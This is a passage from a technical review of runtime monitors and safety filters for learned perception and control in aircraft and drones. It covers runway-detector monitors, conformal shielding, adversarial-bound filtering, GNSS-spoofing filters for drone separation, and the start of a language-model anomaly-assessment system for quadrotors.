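Requiring three alarms looks like a very good tradeoff. In the earlier example, where the network wrongly reported 3 m to the left, the aircraft would move only about 1 cm sideways in 0.37 s. Even an aircraft travelling at 10 m/s and already pointing 8° away from the centreline would move about half a metre sideways in that time.

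Real images give worse results because successive images look alike, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. If the 18 false alarms came in three bursts of six, the aircraft would halt at the first burst even under the four-alarm rule. Missed errors can also come in runs, which would make the delay much longer than the table shows. Designers therefore need to test the rule on continuous recordings, because tests on separate images do not reveal these runs.

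The slow command allows a better compromise. The aircraft could slow down after two alarms and halt after four. If the errors are independent, about 16% of taxis would include an unnecessary slowdown, but almost none would include an unnecessary halt.

### Why landing needs a different rule

An aircraft on approach can't stop, but it can go around while it still has enough power and height. Going around uses fuel and disrupts other traffic. If fog caused the alarm, the next approach may fail for the same reason, and the aircraft may have to divert.

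An aircraft flying at 60 m/s down a 3° slope descends about 3 m each second. If its monitor waits for 2 s of continuous alarms, the aircraft loses about 6 m before it starts to climb. At 150 m from the runway, the aircraft is 2.5 s away and only about 8 m above the ground, so the monitor has almost no time to wait.

The rule should therefore change during the approach. Far from the runway, the system can ignore a few rejected images and continue using its other sensors. Below a set height, it should continue only if several recent images have passed the checks, and otherwise go around.

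### Three kinds of monitor for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that draws a box around the runway in an image. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the correct box was less than 70% of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

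The monitors look for different signs of trouble:

- The operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft is in a situation for which the designers intended the network. In the tests, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° of the centreline direction and at a suitable height and attitude. The monitor did not check the weather, because the dataset did not record it.
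- The out-of-distribution monitor compares the image with the training images. It measures brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejects an image if any of these is extreme.
- The model-behaviour monitor examines values inside the network. During training, it stores the ranges these values take when the network finds the runway correctly. It rejects later detections outside those ranges, so it can reject an image that looks ordinary but produces unusual activity in the network.

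The out-of-distribution and model-behaviour monitors are themselves fitted to data, so somebody has to verify them as well.

The results below are percentages of all test images:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
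| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another. Together they caught 9.7% of the errors. They would have caught 12.7% if no two had caught the same error, so they overlapped only a little.

The gain looks smaller compared with rejecting images at random. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The operating-conditions and out-of-distribution monitors each rejected about a fifth of the images and caught little more than a fifth of the errors. The model-behaviour monitor was clearly better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors.

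With these error rates, the rule of several alarms in a row would also fail. The model-behaviour monitor rejected about 8% of correct results and missed about 80% of wrong ones. If images were independent and three alarms in a row were required, the aircraft in the taxiing example would stop unnecessarily in about 60% of taxis and take an average of 16 s to respond to a persistent error. By then, the aircraft with the stuck 3 m estimate would have left the runway. This is only an illustration, because landing and taxiing images differ, but it shows that requiring repeated alarms cannot make up for a weak monitor.

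### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images to imitate bad weather and camera faults. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. Four of the 15 alterations show how differently the other two monitors performed. The figures are again percentages of all images with that alteration:

| Alteration | Network wrong | Errors caught, out-of-distribution | Errors caught, model behaviour | Correct results rejected, out-of-distribution |
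|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 18.4% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 57.9% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error in heavy noise and medium defocus blur because it rejected every image, which is sensible when the network is wrong on 82% of them. In heavy fog, however, the network was right on about 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those. In medium frosted blur, the two monitors together caught only 11.2% of the errors.

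Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because these conditions are rare. This is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land. But if an aircraft flies into fog, the monitor may reject every image for the rest of the approach, so the aircraft needs to detect the problem early enough to divert. Dario and colleagues also conclude that all three kinds of monitor reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems today.

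A network can report how uncertain its estimate is instead of accepting or rejecting an image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a landing system that does this with sub-pixel precision. Its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, meaning that they match the size of the errors. For example, if the network locates a runway corner to within half a pixel but the satellite position puts that corner six pixels away, one of the two is probably wrong. This comparison would help detect a fault in either source, as long as the uncertainty estimate stays accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

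### Permitting only actions that are safe for every likely position

A system can also use uncertainty about the aircraft's position to limit what the aircraft does. It works out which positions could have produced an image and permits only actions that would be safe at all of those positions.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction, the method that set the alert threshold for test pilots in the earlier example. They represent the aircraft's place on the taxiway as one of 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. They use calibration images whose true states are known to make the network return a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

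A shield, a kind of safety filter, then decides whether the aircraft may go left, right or straight ahead. For each state and action, software calculates the chance that the aircraft will leave the taxiway or turn too far within five steps, even if it steers as safely as possible afterwards. The shield forbids the action in that state if this chance exceeds a limit, which was 10%, 20% or 30% in the tests. The aircraft may take only the actions that the shield permits for every state in the set.

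Suppose the set contains "slightly left" and "far left". Steering right is safe in both cases, so the shield permits it. If the set also contains "far right", steering right could take the aircraft off the taxiway, and the shield may not permit any action, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck.

They tested the method with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot, using a model checker to calculate the probabilities of all possible outcomes for runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures but made the robot get stuck more often. Some of the reduction came from the robot getting stuck before it could leave the taxiway. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than one whose shield assumed that the network was always right, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

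### What the shield guarantees

The main theorem in Scarbro and colleagues covers an aircraft that always knows its true state, starts safely and never gets stuck. If the shield's limit is λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most:

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With a limit of 10% per step, this gives a bound of 41% over five steps and 96% over 30. The real risk may be much lower, but a 96% bound is too weak to be useful. A bound of 1% over 30 steps would require a limit of about 0.03% per step, which would probably leave the aircraft stuck much more often.

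The theorem does not cover the camera-based system, for which Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that each permitted action is safe with a chosen probability, provided the aircraft perceives its state correctly afterwards. Even this limited guarantee requires the calibration images to resemble those the aircraft will see in use. But the shield changes how the aircraft moves, and therefore which images it sees. They propose collecting new calibration images with the shield active and repeating the process, but leave this to future work.

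A 95% probability for each image also gives a weaker guarantee over a whole run. If errors were independent, the chance that every set in a 30-step run contained the true state would be only 21%. A set that misses the true state need not cause a departure, because the aircraft can often recover at the next step, but the per-image probability does not measure how often the aircraft will recover.

### Bounds on a deliberately altered image

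GUARDIAN, the system by Rober and colleagues, protects an aircraft against adversarial attacks, in which somebody makes small changes to an image to mislead the network. It works as follows:

1. The designers assume a maximum change ε to each pixel.
2. Verification software calculates the lowest and highest position and heading that the network could report for any image within that limit.
3. GUARDIAN widens this range by the network's largest error on unaltered images.
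4. A safety filter checks whether the planned steering would keep the aircraft in its safe set from every state in the range, even with the worst permitted disturbance.
5. If it would, the command goes through. Otherwise, the filter applies the steering that gives the best result for the worst state.

For example, the network may estimate that the aircraft is 6 m right of the centreline. If a permitted change to the image could have shifted this estimate anywhere from 4 m to 8.5 m, and the network's ordinary error is at most 0.5 m, the true position is between 3.5 m and 9 m. The filter must therefore allow for the aircraft being only 1 m from the runway edge.

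In the simulated taxiing test, an attack with ε = 0.021 took the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on with GUARDIAN. Each calculation took about 0.032 s, within the 0.1 s between steering commands. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths consistent with the calculated ranges, and all stayed on the runway. For about 3 m of the route, the range extended beyond the safe set, but the filter commanded a full right turn, which moved every possible position in a safe direction.

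The guarantee holds only if the aircraft starts in its safe set and the pixel changes, the network's error and the disturbances all stay within their limits. The error limit is the hardest to justify, because calibration cannot show the largest error in untested scenes. Fog or glare may also change many pixels by more than ε. An out-of-distribution monitor could reject these images before GUARDIAN uses them.

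The 100,000 simulated paths tested whether the steering was safe if the calculated range was right. They did not test these assumptions, because Rober and colleagues kept every simulated position inside that range. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, so the test avoided the known difficulty of verifying larger networks.

The proof also requires that, near the edge of the safe set, one steering direction must improve safety for every at-risk state in the range. This fails if the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, because steering right would help at one edge and make things worse at the other. GUARDIAN has to check this condition during the taxi because the width of the range depends on the image.

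Scarbro and colleagues' robot gets stuck for much the same reason. Steering cannot resolve the ambiguity, but braking can stop the aircraft before it reaches either edge. GUARDIAN's simulated aircraft always travels at 5 m/s, so it would need a separate function to slow or stop it, like the one from Collins Aerospace. An aircraft on approach would have to begin a go-around while it was still high enough to climb away safely.

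## Drones with degraded satellite navigation: correct the input or override the action

A taxiing aircraft can brake when its position is uncertain. Slowing down is riskier for a delivery drone in a stream of traffic, because avoiding the drone ahead may bring it too close to the one behind. The drone also relies on the positions its neighbours broadcast from their own satellite receivers, so one faulty receiver misleads every drone nearby.

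Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated drones with degraded satellite navigation and compared two safety filters for a learned controller. One filter overrides the controller's commands, and the other corrects the traffic data the controller receives. Correcting the data prevented about 90% of close encounters, while overriding the commands made no measurable difference.

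### How the simulated drones keep apart

The drones fly along fixed routes that cross and merge, and they avoid each other only by changing speed. Once a second, a neural network on each drone chooses whether the drone slows down by 2.57 m/s, holds its speed or speeds up by 2.57 m/s. It uses the drone's own position, heading and speed and those its neighbours broadcast.

The network, called a policy, learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and becoming more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. The reward favoured efficient flights and penalised drones for getting too close to each other. With accurate data, the policy almost always keeps the drones at least 100 m apart, the study's separation standard. Anything closer counts as a close encounter.

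In a city, satellite signals bounce off buildings and arrive late, which causes position errors. An attacker can also transmit false signals, a technique called spoofing. The simulation represents both with one formula:

o = (1 − R) × s + R × ξ

Here s is the true state of the traffic and o is what the drone observes. The simulated adversary picks the false state ξ to hide danger, for example by making two drones look further apart. The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 m on each axis and 2 m/s in speed. R sets the severity from 0 to 1, so at R = 0.5, positions can be wrong by up to 30 m.

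### The most dangerous traffic the data allow

Both filters first work out the most dangerous traffic consistent with the observations. The drone does not know the real value of R, so the designers assume a value, R_max. At R_max = 0.7, the filters allow for errors of 0.7 × 60 = 42 m in each drone's position and 1.4 m/s in its speed.

Suppose a drone observes another 200 m ahead on the same straight route. The rear drone may actually be 42 m further forward, and the front drone 42 m further back. The worst-case gap is therefore 200 − 42 − 42 = 116 m, only 16 m more than the 100 m standard. If the rear drone appears to fly at 20 m/s and the front drone at 15 m/s, the observed closing speed is 5 m/s, but the worst case is 7.8 m/s.

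The 84 m reduction applies when the drones are lined up along one axis of the map. The error limit applies to each axis separately, so a diagonal gap shrinks by more. An observed gap of 200 m becomes 116 m if one drone is due east of the other, but 81 m if it is to the north-east. Real navigation errors don't depend on the map's axes, so a circular limit would be more sensible.

### Overriding the action

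The action filter measures danger with a barrier function, which is positive when the drones have some margin and negative when they do not:

h(s) = (‖r‖² − D²) + α × (r · v)

- r is the drone's position relative to its neighbour, and ‖r‖ is the distance between them.
- D is the required separation of 100 m.
- v is the drone's velocity relative to its neighbour.
- r · v is negative when the drones are closing and positive when they are moving apart. On a single axis, its size is the distance multiplied by the closing speed.
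- α is a number of seconds that sets how much the closing speed counts.

The filter permits an action only if it meets this condition:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

The constant γ limits the fraction of the margin the drone may lose in one step. A smaller γ is more cautious, as *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains for racing cars. Zongo and Wei used 0.2, so a positive margin may shrink by at most 20% each second and cannot become negative. If the margin is already negative, the drone must recover at least 20% of the deficit.

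In the example, with α = 5 s, the observed data give h = 200² − 100² − 5 × 200 × 5 = 25,000. The worst case gives 116² − 100² − 5 × 116 × 7.8 = −1,068, so the next value must be at least −854:

| Action of the drone behind | Gap after 1 s | Closing speed | Next h | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 110.8 m | 5.2 m/s | −627 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 108.2 m | 7.8 m/s | −2,513 | No |
| Speed up | 105.6 m | 10.4 m/s | −4,319 | No |

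If the policy chose to hold its speed, the filter would make the drone slow down. When several actions pass, the filter takes the one closest to the policy's choice, and if none passes, it takes the one with the highest h at the next step. The drone always gets one of three fixed commands, whereas Guardrails on the X-62A could blend the pilot's command with the backup's in any proportion.

### Correcting the input

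The observation filter replaces the observed positions and speeds with the same worst-case values and runs the policy on them. In the example, the policy receives a gap of 116 m and a closing speed of 7.8 m/s, and the drone carries out the resulting action without testing it first.

This method corrects the inputs, the second of the seven responses listed earlier, but it chooses pessimistic positions instead of the usual most likely ones. It relies on the policy having learned to respond well to close traffic. It needs no retraining and adds only one more run of the network each second.

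### What the simulations found

Zongo and Wei simulated about 65 drones per episode and ran 100 episodes for each setting. The table gives close encounters per episode with an assumed error of 42 m:

| Real severity R | Largest position error | No correction | Input correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
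| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over the levels tested | | 0.24 | 0.02 |

On average, close encounters fell from one per 270 flights to one per 3,250, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m. The correction also helped when the real error was larger than the assumed 42 m. At R = 1, the adversary can make a gap look 120 m longer than it is, and the correction removes 84 m of that error.

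With healthy navigation, encounters rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the correction was used, or from two to eight in 100 episodes. That is too few to be conclusive. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. But the increase is plausible, because a drone that slows down for a conflict that doesn't exist can obstruct the one behind. The researchers also saw more encounters than normal at R = 0 when they assumed the full 60 m error. Assuming only 6 m left encounters high once R reached 0.25.

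The action filter did not measurably improve safety at any assumed error. With an assumed error of 42 m or less, it changed relatively few of the policy's decisions. At 60 m, it changed almost all of them when the real errors were small.

### Why overriding achieved so little

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to the barrier's short horizon. The barrier checks only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, so changing one action can spoil the whole sequence. A shortage of permitted actions does not explain the result, because at least one action almost always passed the barrier's check.

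For example, suppose two drones are each 200 m from a crossing and flying at the same speed. For each drone, the one-step test assumes that the other will hold its speed, so it favours slowing down. If both slow down equally, they still reach the crossing together. A policy that had learned to send one drone through first would do better, but the filter could override it.

The barrier also depends heavily on α. For drones closing directly at 20 m/s, h becomes negative at these distances:

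| α | Distance at which h becomes negative |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 110 m |
| 5 s | 162 m |
| 10 s | 241 m |
| 20 s | 424 m |

At α = 20 s, the filter treats drones as already in danger while they are still more than 400 m apart. If the closing speed stays at 20 m/s, h also rises from −50,000 to −40,000 as the gap shrinks from 200 m to 100 m, so the barrier value improves even though the drones are getting closer.

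The simulations are consistent with this. With the action filter, the encounter rate was moderate at α = 1 s, close to the unfiltered rate at 10 s, and above it at 20 s, which suggests that a better-tuned filter might have helped somewhat. Input correction worked about equally well at all four values of α, since the policy itself determines how much the closing speed affects its actions.

The study is therefore good evidence against adding this barrier to this policy, but weaker evidence against overriding actions in general. Engineers designed the barrier by hand and added it after training, and it could choose from only three actions. Zongo and Wei acknowledge these limits and point to other work that trains the barrier and the policy together. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) addresses the short horizon. It notes that the usual filter minimises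 the present intervention without considering its effect on later ones, and proposes learning the cost of those later interventions. A fair comparison would test input correction against a filter of that kind.

### What the guarantee covers

The action filter's one advantage is that its guarantee does not depend on the policy. If the drone starts with a positive margin and every action meets the one-step condition, the margin stays positive even if the policy is badly trained. Input correction has no such guarantee, because the policy can still speed up the drone when it receives a gap of 116 m. This difference may matter more to a certifier than the encounter rates do.

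However, the guarantee did not prevent encounters in the simulation. With an assumed error of 60 m, the filter allowed for every simulated error and nearly always had a permitted action, yet it gave no measurable gain, so some other condition of the guarantee must have failed. It may have been the starting margin, which is already negative in the example of the two drones 200 m apart. It may also have been the assumption that neighbours hold their speed for the next second, since every drone is adjusting its own. The guarantee depends on this assumption about other drones even if it does not depend on the drone's own policy.

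Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, that a guarantee is independent of the controller only if the filter produces a set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe one. Testing proposals one at a time is not enough if the controller can try again after a rejection. If each test has an independent 5% chance of passing an unsafe action, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals will pass.

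They also prove a limit that no filter can avoid. Suppose two drones approach a merge and one appears to be 50 m ahead. With an error of 42 m for each, it could really be anywhere from 134 m ahead to 34 m behind. Slowing down may be safe in one case and unsafe in the other. For two states that require different safe decisions, the limit is:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the chance that the filter permits an unsafe action, β is the chance that it fails to permit a useful one, and δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the designers accept an ᾱ of 5%, β must be at least 0.85. The filter can then permit a useful action at most 15% of the time, and the drone must otherwise use a backup. The simulated drones can only change speed, so they cannot use a backup such as climbing out of the traffic.

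A simpler rule is to enlarge the required separation by the possible error. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), which covers emergency landings in traffic, proves that this keeps the true separation at or above the original requirement as long as the errors stay within their limits. In the example, the drones would have to appear at least 184 m apart. The rule doesn't depend on a learned policy, but the planner still has to keep the larger distance, which may be impossible where busy routes merge.

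### A separate worst case for each action

Input correction gives the policy a single set of pessimistic distances, which may be geometrically impossible. Suppose a drone has one neighbour 200 m ahead and another 200 m behind. The formulas treat each pair separately, so they would reduce both gaps to 116 m. But the drone cannot be 42 m further forward and 42 m further back at the same time. The neighbours appear 400 m apart, and their own errors could reduce this to no less than 316 m, yet the corrected gaps add up to only 232 m. This may be another reason the correction causes trouble when navigation is healthy.

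*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes a method that uses a network to estimate the future reward of each action. For every action, the method calculates a lower bound on this estimate over all states within the error limit, then chooses the action with the highest bound. Because it doesn't assume a single state for all actions, slowing down can have a different worst case, such as a drone close behind, than speeding up.

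In simulations of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, the method reduced collisions when an adversary or random noise altered the pedestrian's observed position. Each decision took about 2 ms, compared with 0.3 ms without the calculation. The method again had problems when the error limit was too large, and at the highest setting the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. The method seems well suited to the drones because they have only three actions, but its bound depends on the accuracy of the learned reward estimates and doesn't prove that the drones will stay 100 m apart.

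### The error limit is a guess

All these methods need a limit on the navigation error. Zongo and Wei suggest assuming 42 to 60 m in streets between tall buildings and 24 to 30 m in suburbs. One of their sources for urban errors, *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons*, used a receiver on a road vehicle and studied errors in the measured distance to each satellite, which differ from errors in a flying drone's position.

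Other street-level measurements show how uncertain the limit is. *3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation in Urban Canyons* (2021) reports a mean position error of about 31 m for a consumer receiver in one location. According to *Seamless Accurate Positioning in Deep Urban Area based on Mode Switching* (2022), reflections can cause errors of about 100 m, and of several hundred metres in the deepest street canyons. A drone should get more accurate positions above the rooftops, but may lose that advantage when it descends to make a delivery.

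The study also assumes that headings are correct, because drones measure them with a magnetometer and inertial sensors. Zongo and Wei warn that an adversary who altered headings might make a head-on approach look like a crossing. Correcting the positions would not fix this, because the policy would still receive the wrong heading.

### Switching the correction on only when needed

A fault detector could start the correction only when navigation degrades. The study did not test this, so what follows is an inference from its rates for R = 0.5. It assumes a detector that misses 10% of degraded episodes and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy ones.

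| Strategy | Encounters per episode, 5% of episodes degraded | Encounters per episode, 50% degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 0.035 | 0.165 |
| Always correct | 0.077 | 0.045 |
| Correct when the detector gives an alarm | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Correct with a perfect detector | 0.020 | 0.015 |

Constant correction is better than none only if navigation is degraded in more than about one episode in six, so for most operators it would probably do more harm than good. Using the imperfect detector to trigger correction beats both strategies in each column, so it would remove most of that harm, but not all, because false alarms would still trigger correction when navigation is healthy.

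Errors that grow slowly are the hardest to detect. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that spoofing which imitates natural drift can stay below a monitor's threshold. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) tests a detector for such spoofing that monitors a learned estimate of how well the flight is going and raises an alarm when the pattern of the estimates changes. In 20 simulated episodes, the detector was almost perfectly accurate and had fewer misses and false alarms overall than three other detectors.

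That attack pulled the drone away from its goal, so the estimate stayed low. The adversary in Zongo and Wei makes traffic look safer than it is, which could make the estimate look normal. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes a similar attack that starts only when the drone approaches an obstacle and gradually makes the clearance look larger. A detector that relies on the learned estimate might miss both, so comparing the satellite position with independent sensors would be safer.

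A drone's detector also checks only that drone's receiver, but half of the 84 m correction allows for errors in the neighbour's position, so each drone would have to broadcast whether its navigation is healthy. If the correction starts abruptly, every neighbour appears to jump up to 84 m closer within a second, which could make several drones brake at once. Increasing the correction gradually would avoid the jump but leave the drones less protected at first.

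A live estimate of the error would be better than an on-off switch. In *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (Panda and Guo, 2026), the navigation software continually adjusts the weight it gives satellite data by comparing them with its own predictions. If this weight could be converted into a reliable error limit, the correction could be 10 m in an open suburb and 42 m between towers, but it is hard to prove that the limit is large enough.

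### Training the policy for navigation faults

The policy in these tests had never been trained on wrong data. An earlier paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), trained a similar policy to cope with such faults. Training began with accurate data and continued with data that an adversary sometimes altered. One added term in the training objective encouraged the policy to choose similar actions for true and altered data, and a second encouraged it to stay close to its original behaviour when the data were accurate. Without the second term, the policy performed badly even when navigation was working normally.

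The trained policy had almost no close encounters until the adversary altered about 35% of the observations, compared with 25% for the original policy. When the adversary altered 95%, the trained policy had about five close encounters per episode and the original had about 18. Both policies performed about equally well on accurate data, whereas input correction reduced performance when navigation was healthy.

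These numbers cannot be compared directly with those for the filters, because the two papers define the severity R differently. In the training paper, R is the chance that an observation is wrong, and a wrong one can be off by the full 60 m, 2 m/s and 5° of heading. In the filter study, the data are always wrong, and R sets the size of the error. The training paper also treats errors at successive moments as independent. Zongo and colleagues expect less benefit against a spoofer that shifts the position steadily in one direction.

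The two adversaries also seem to work in opposite directions. During training, the adversary calculates each altered observation as:

altered observation = true state − κ × sign(∇V)

Here κ is the largest permitted error, and ∇V shows how the expected future reward V changes with each part of the observation. The formula lowers V, which is lower when other drones are close, so the altered traffic tends to look more dangerous than it is. The adversary in the filter study instead makes traffic look safer.

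Zongo and Wei expect the two methods to complement each other but have not tested them together. The training might make the policy respond less to input correction. The correction works because the policy acts more cautiously when traffic looks closer, but the training makes the policy more likely to choose the same action even when an adversary makes traffic look worse. The effect may be slight because the training term has a small weight, but designers should test the combination before relying on it.

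A drone could also carry several policies and switch between them. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained policies against attacks of different strengths. Software chose among them in flight, based on how far the expected reward had shifted from normal. In simulation, switching gave shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than a single robust policy. For navigation faults, the drone could keep its original policy for healthy data and use input correction or a specially trained policy when a detector gives an alarm. It would still need a reliable detector, and the designers would have to check that switching mid-encounter doesn't disrupt a manoeuvre the first policy had begun.

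## Quadrotors that ask a language model what an anomaly means

A monitor can detect that a scene is unusual without showing whether it is dangerous. Suppose a drone is about to land and its camera picks up an object that was absent on earlier flights. The out-of-distribution monitors for runway images would reject the picture whatever the object was. But the drone should land as planned if the object is a keyboard beside the landing pad, and land elsewhere if the object is another drone parked on the pad.

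*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, defines a semantic anomaly as a case that causes a failure although no single component is at fault. Its examples come from Tesla cars, which have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards and disengaged their autopilot because a truck was carrying unlit traffic lights. Engineers cannot list every such scene in advance. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, has enough general knowledge to recognise many of them, but it can take several seconds to answer.

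*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a language model in flight despite this delay. A fast detector flags anomalies, and a slower language model assesses the hazard. Until the language model responds, the flight controller keeps the aircraft able to follow either the normal route or any of the recovery routes.

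### Comparing the scene with past flights

The fast detector works on text. An object detector first lists what the camera sees, such as "drone on the red box". A small language model then turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector compares this vector with stored ones from earlier safe flights:

score = −(highest cosine similarity with any stored vector)

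Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A score near −1 means the drone has encountered something very similar before. In most of the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes scored below it.

The other 5% of ordinary scenes cause false alarms. At ten checks a second, that would be one every two seconds on average. That rate would be intolerable if each alarm ended the flight, but here an alarm only triggers a query to the language model and slows the quadrotor somewhat.

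Sinha and colleagues tested the detector on written scenes for an air taxi, in which a flying bird was ordinary and a large swarming flock was not:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vector comparison, Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 94% |
| Vector comparison, MPNet (110 million parameters) | 93% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 86% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 75% |

The small models did better largely because they could compare each scene with a record of ordinary scenes, and GPT-4 had no such record. The record covered nearly every ordinary object in the test. A new drone would have a much smaller record, so it would raise more false alarms.

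The detector also depends on the description it receives. On images from a driving simulator, Mistral reached 94% accuracy when the researchers corrected the object detector's mistakes, but at best about 70% when they did not. They attribute many of those mistakes to the simulator's unrealistic images, but nobody can correct a drone's descriptions during flight.

### Keeping the recovery routes open

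Before the flight, engineers give AESOP a few recovery areas, such as a field for landing or a zone for hovering. After an alarm, the language model receives a description of the scene and the available options. It returns either "continue" or the number of a recovery area.

A drone that keeps flying at 2 m/s after an alarm travels 6 m while it waits 3 seconds for the language model's answer, so every recovery route must still be reachable from there. Suppose the drone can reach a field only if it turns off within 5 m of where the alarm sounded. At 2 m/s, it will have passed the turn by the time the answer arrives. If it slows to an average of 1.5 m/s, it covers 4.5 m and can still turn.

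AESOP builds this requirement into its flight controller, which replans about ten times a second. For every recovery area i on offer, the controller must find a series of commands u and predicted states x that meet these conditions:

- x⁽ⁱ⁾₀ = current state, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ₖ₊₁ = f(x⁽ⁱ⁾ₖ, u⁽ⁱ⁾ₖ)
- every x⁽ⁱ⁾ₖ and u⁽ⁱ⁾ₖ is within the drone's limits
- the final state, after T + 1 steps, is in recovery area Rᵢ
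- u⁽ⁱ⁾ₖ = u⁽ʲ⁾ₖ for k = 0 to K and for every other recovery area j on offer

Here f is the model of how the drone moves, K is the longest time the answer may take, and T is the planning horizon, which must be longer than K. Every recovery route starts at the drone's current position, obeys the drone's limits and ends in its own area. The routes are identical until the answer is due, so the drone can fly the shared part before a route is chosen.

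The normal route has to share only its first command with the recovery routes, so the drone can take one step towards its goal and check again. After an alarm, the controller shortens K and T at every step, and the drone usually slows down to keep the recovery routes available. AESOP extends the earlier rule that a backup must work from the state the aircraft has reached when the switch takes effect, applying it to several backups and a delay of seconds.

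The delay depends heavily on the language model. Sinha and colleagues measured the response times of two models over the internet, which correspond to these distances without braking:

| Response time | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, average of 3.1 s | 3.1 m | 6.2 m | 62 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, limit of 4.3 s | 4.3 m | 8.6 m | 86 m |
| GPT-4, average of 18.9 s | 19 m | 38 m | 378 m |

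The planner on their real drone looked 10 s ahead, so it could not have waited for GPT-4.

### 500 simulated flights and a few real ones

In the main simulation, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment in each of 500 flights. The drone had four possible recovery areas, and the planner looked 4 s ahead and allowed 1.5 s for the answer. Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two planners that ignored the delay:

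| Planner | Keeps recovery routes open before the alarm | Allows for the delay | Reached the chosen area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | No | 15% |
| Earlier fallback planner | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Keeping recovery routes open helped little by itself, because the available routes changed while the drone waited for the language model. In one flight, the earlier planner had routes to two grassy areas when the alarm sounded. By the time the language model chose grass, the planner's routes led instead to a rooftop and a car park, and the drone crash-landed.

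The comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, a quadrotor that stops and hovers at every alarm. It would probably also reach its recovery area in most cases. AESOP's advantage would be shorter delays after harmless anomalies. The method would matter more for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in midair.

The real quadrotor flew at no more than 1 m/s and tried to land on a red box among scattered objects. It could instead divert to a blue box or hover in a holding zone. GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed the anomalies.

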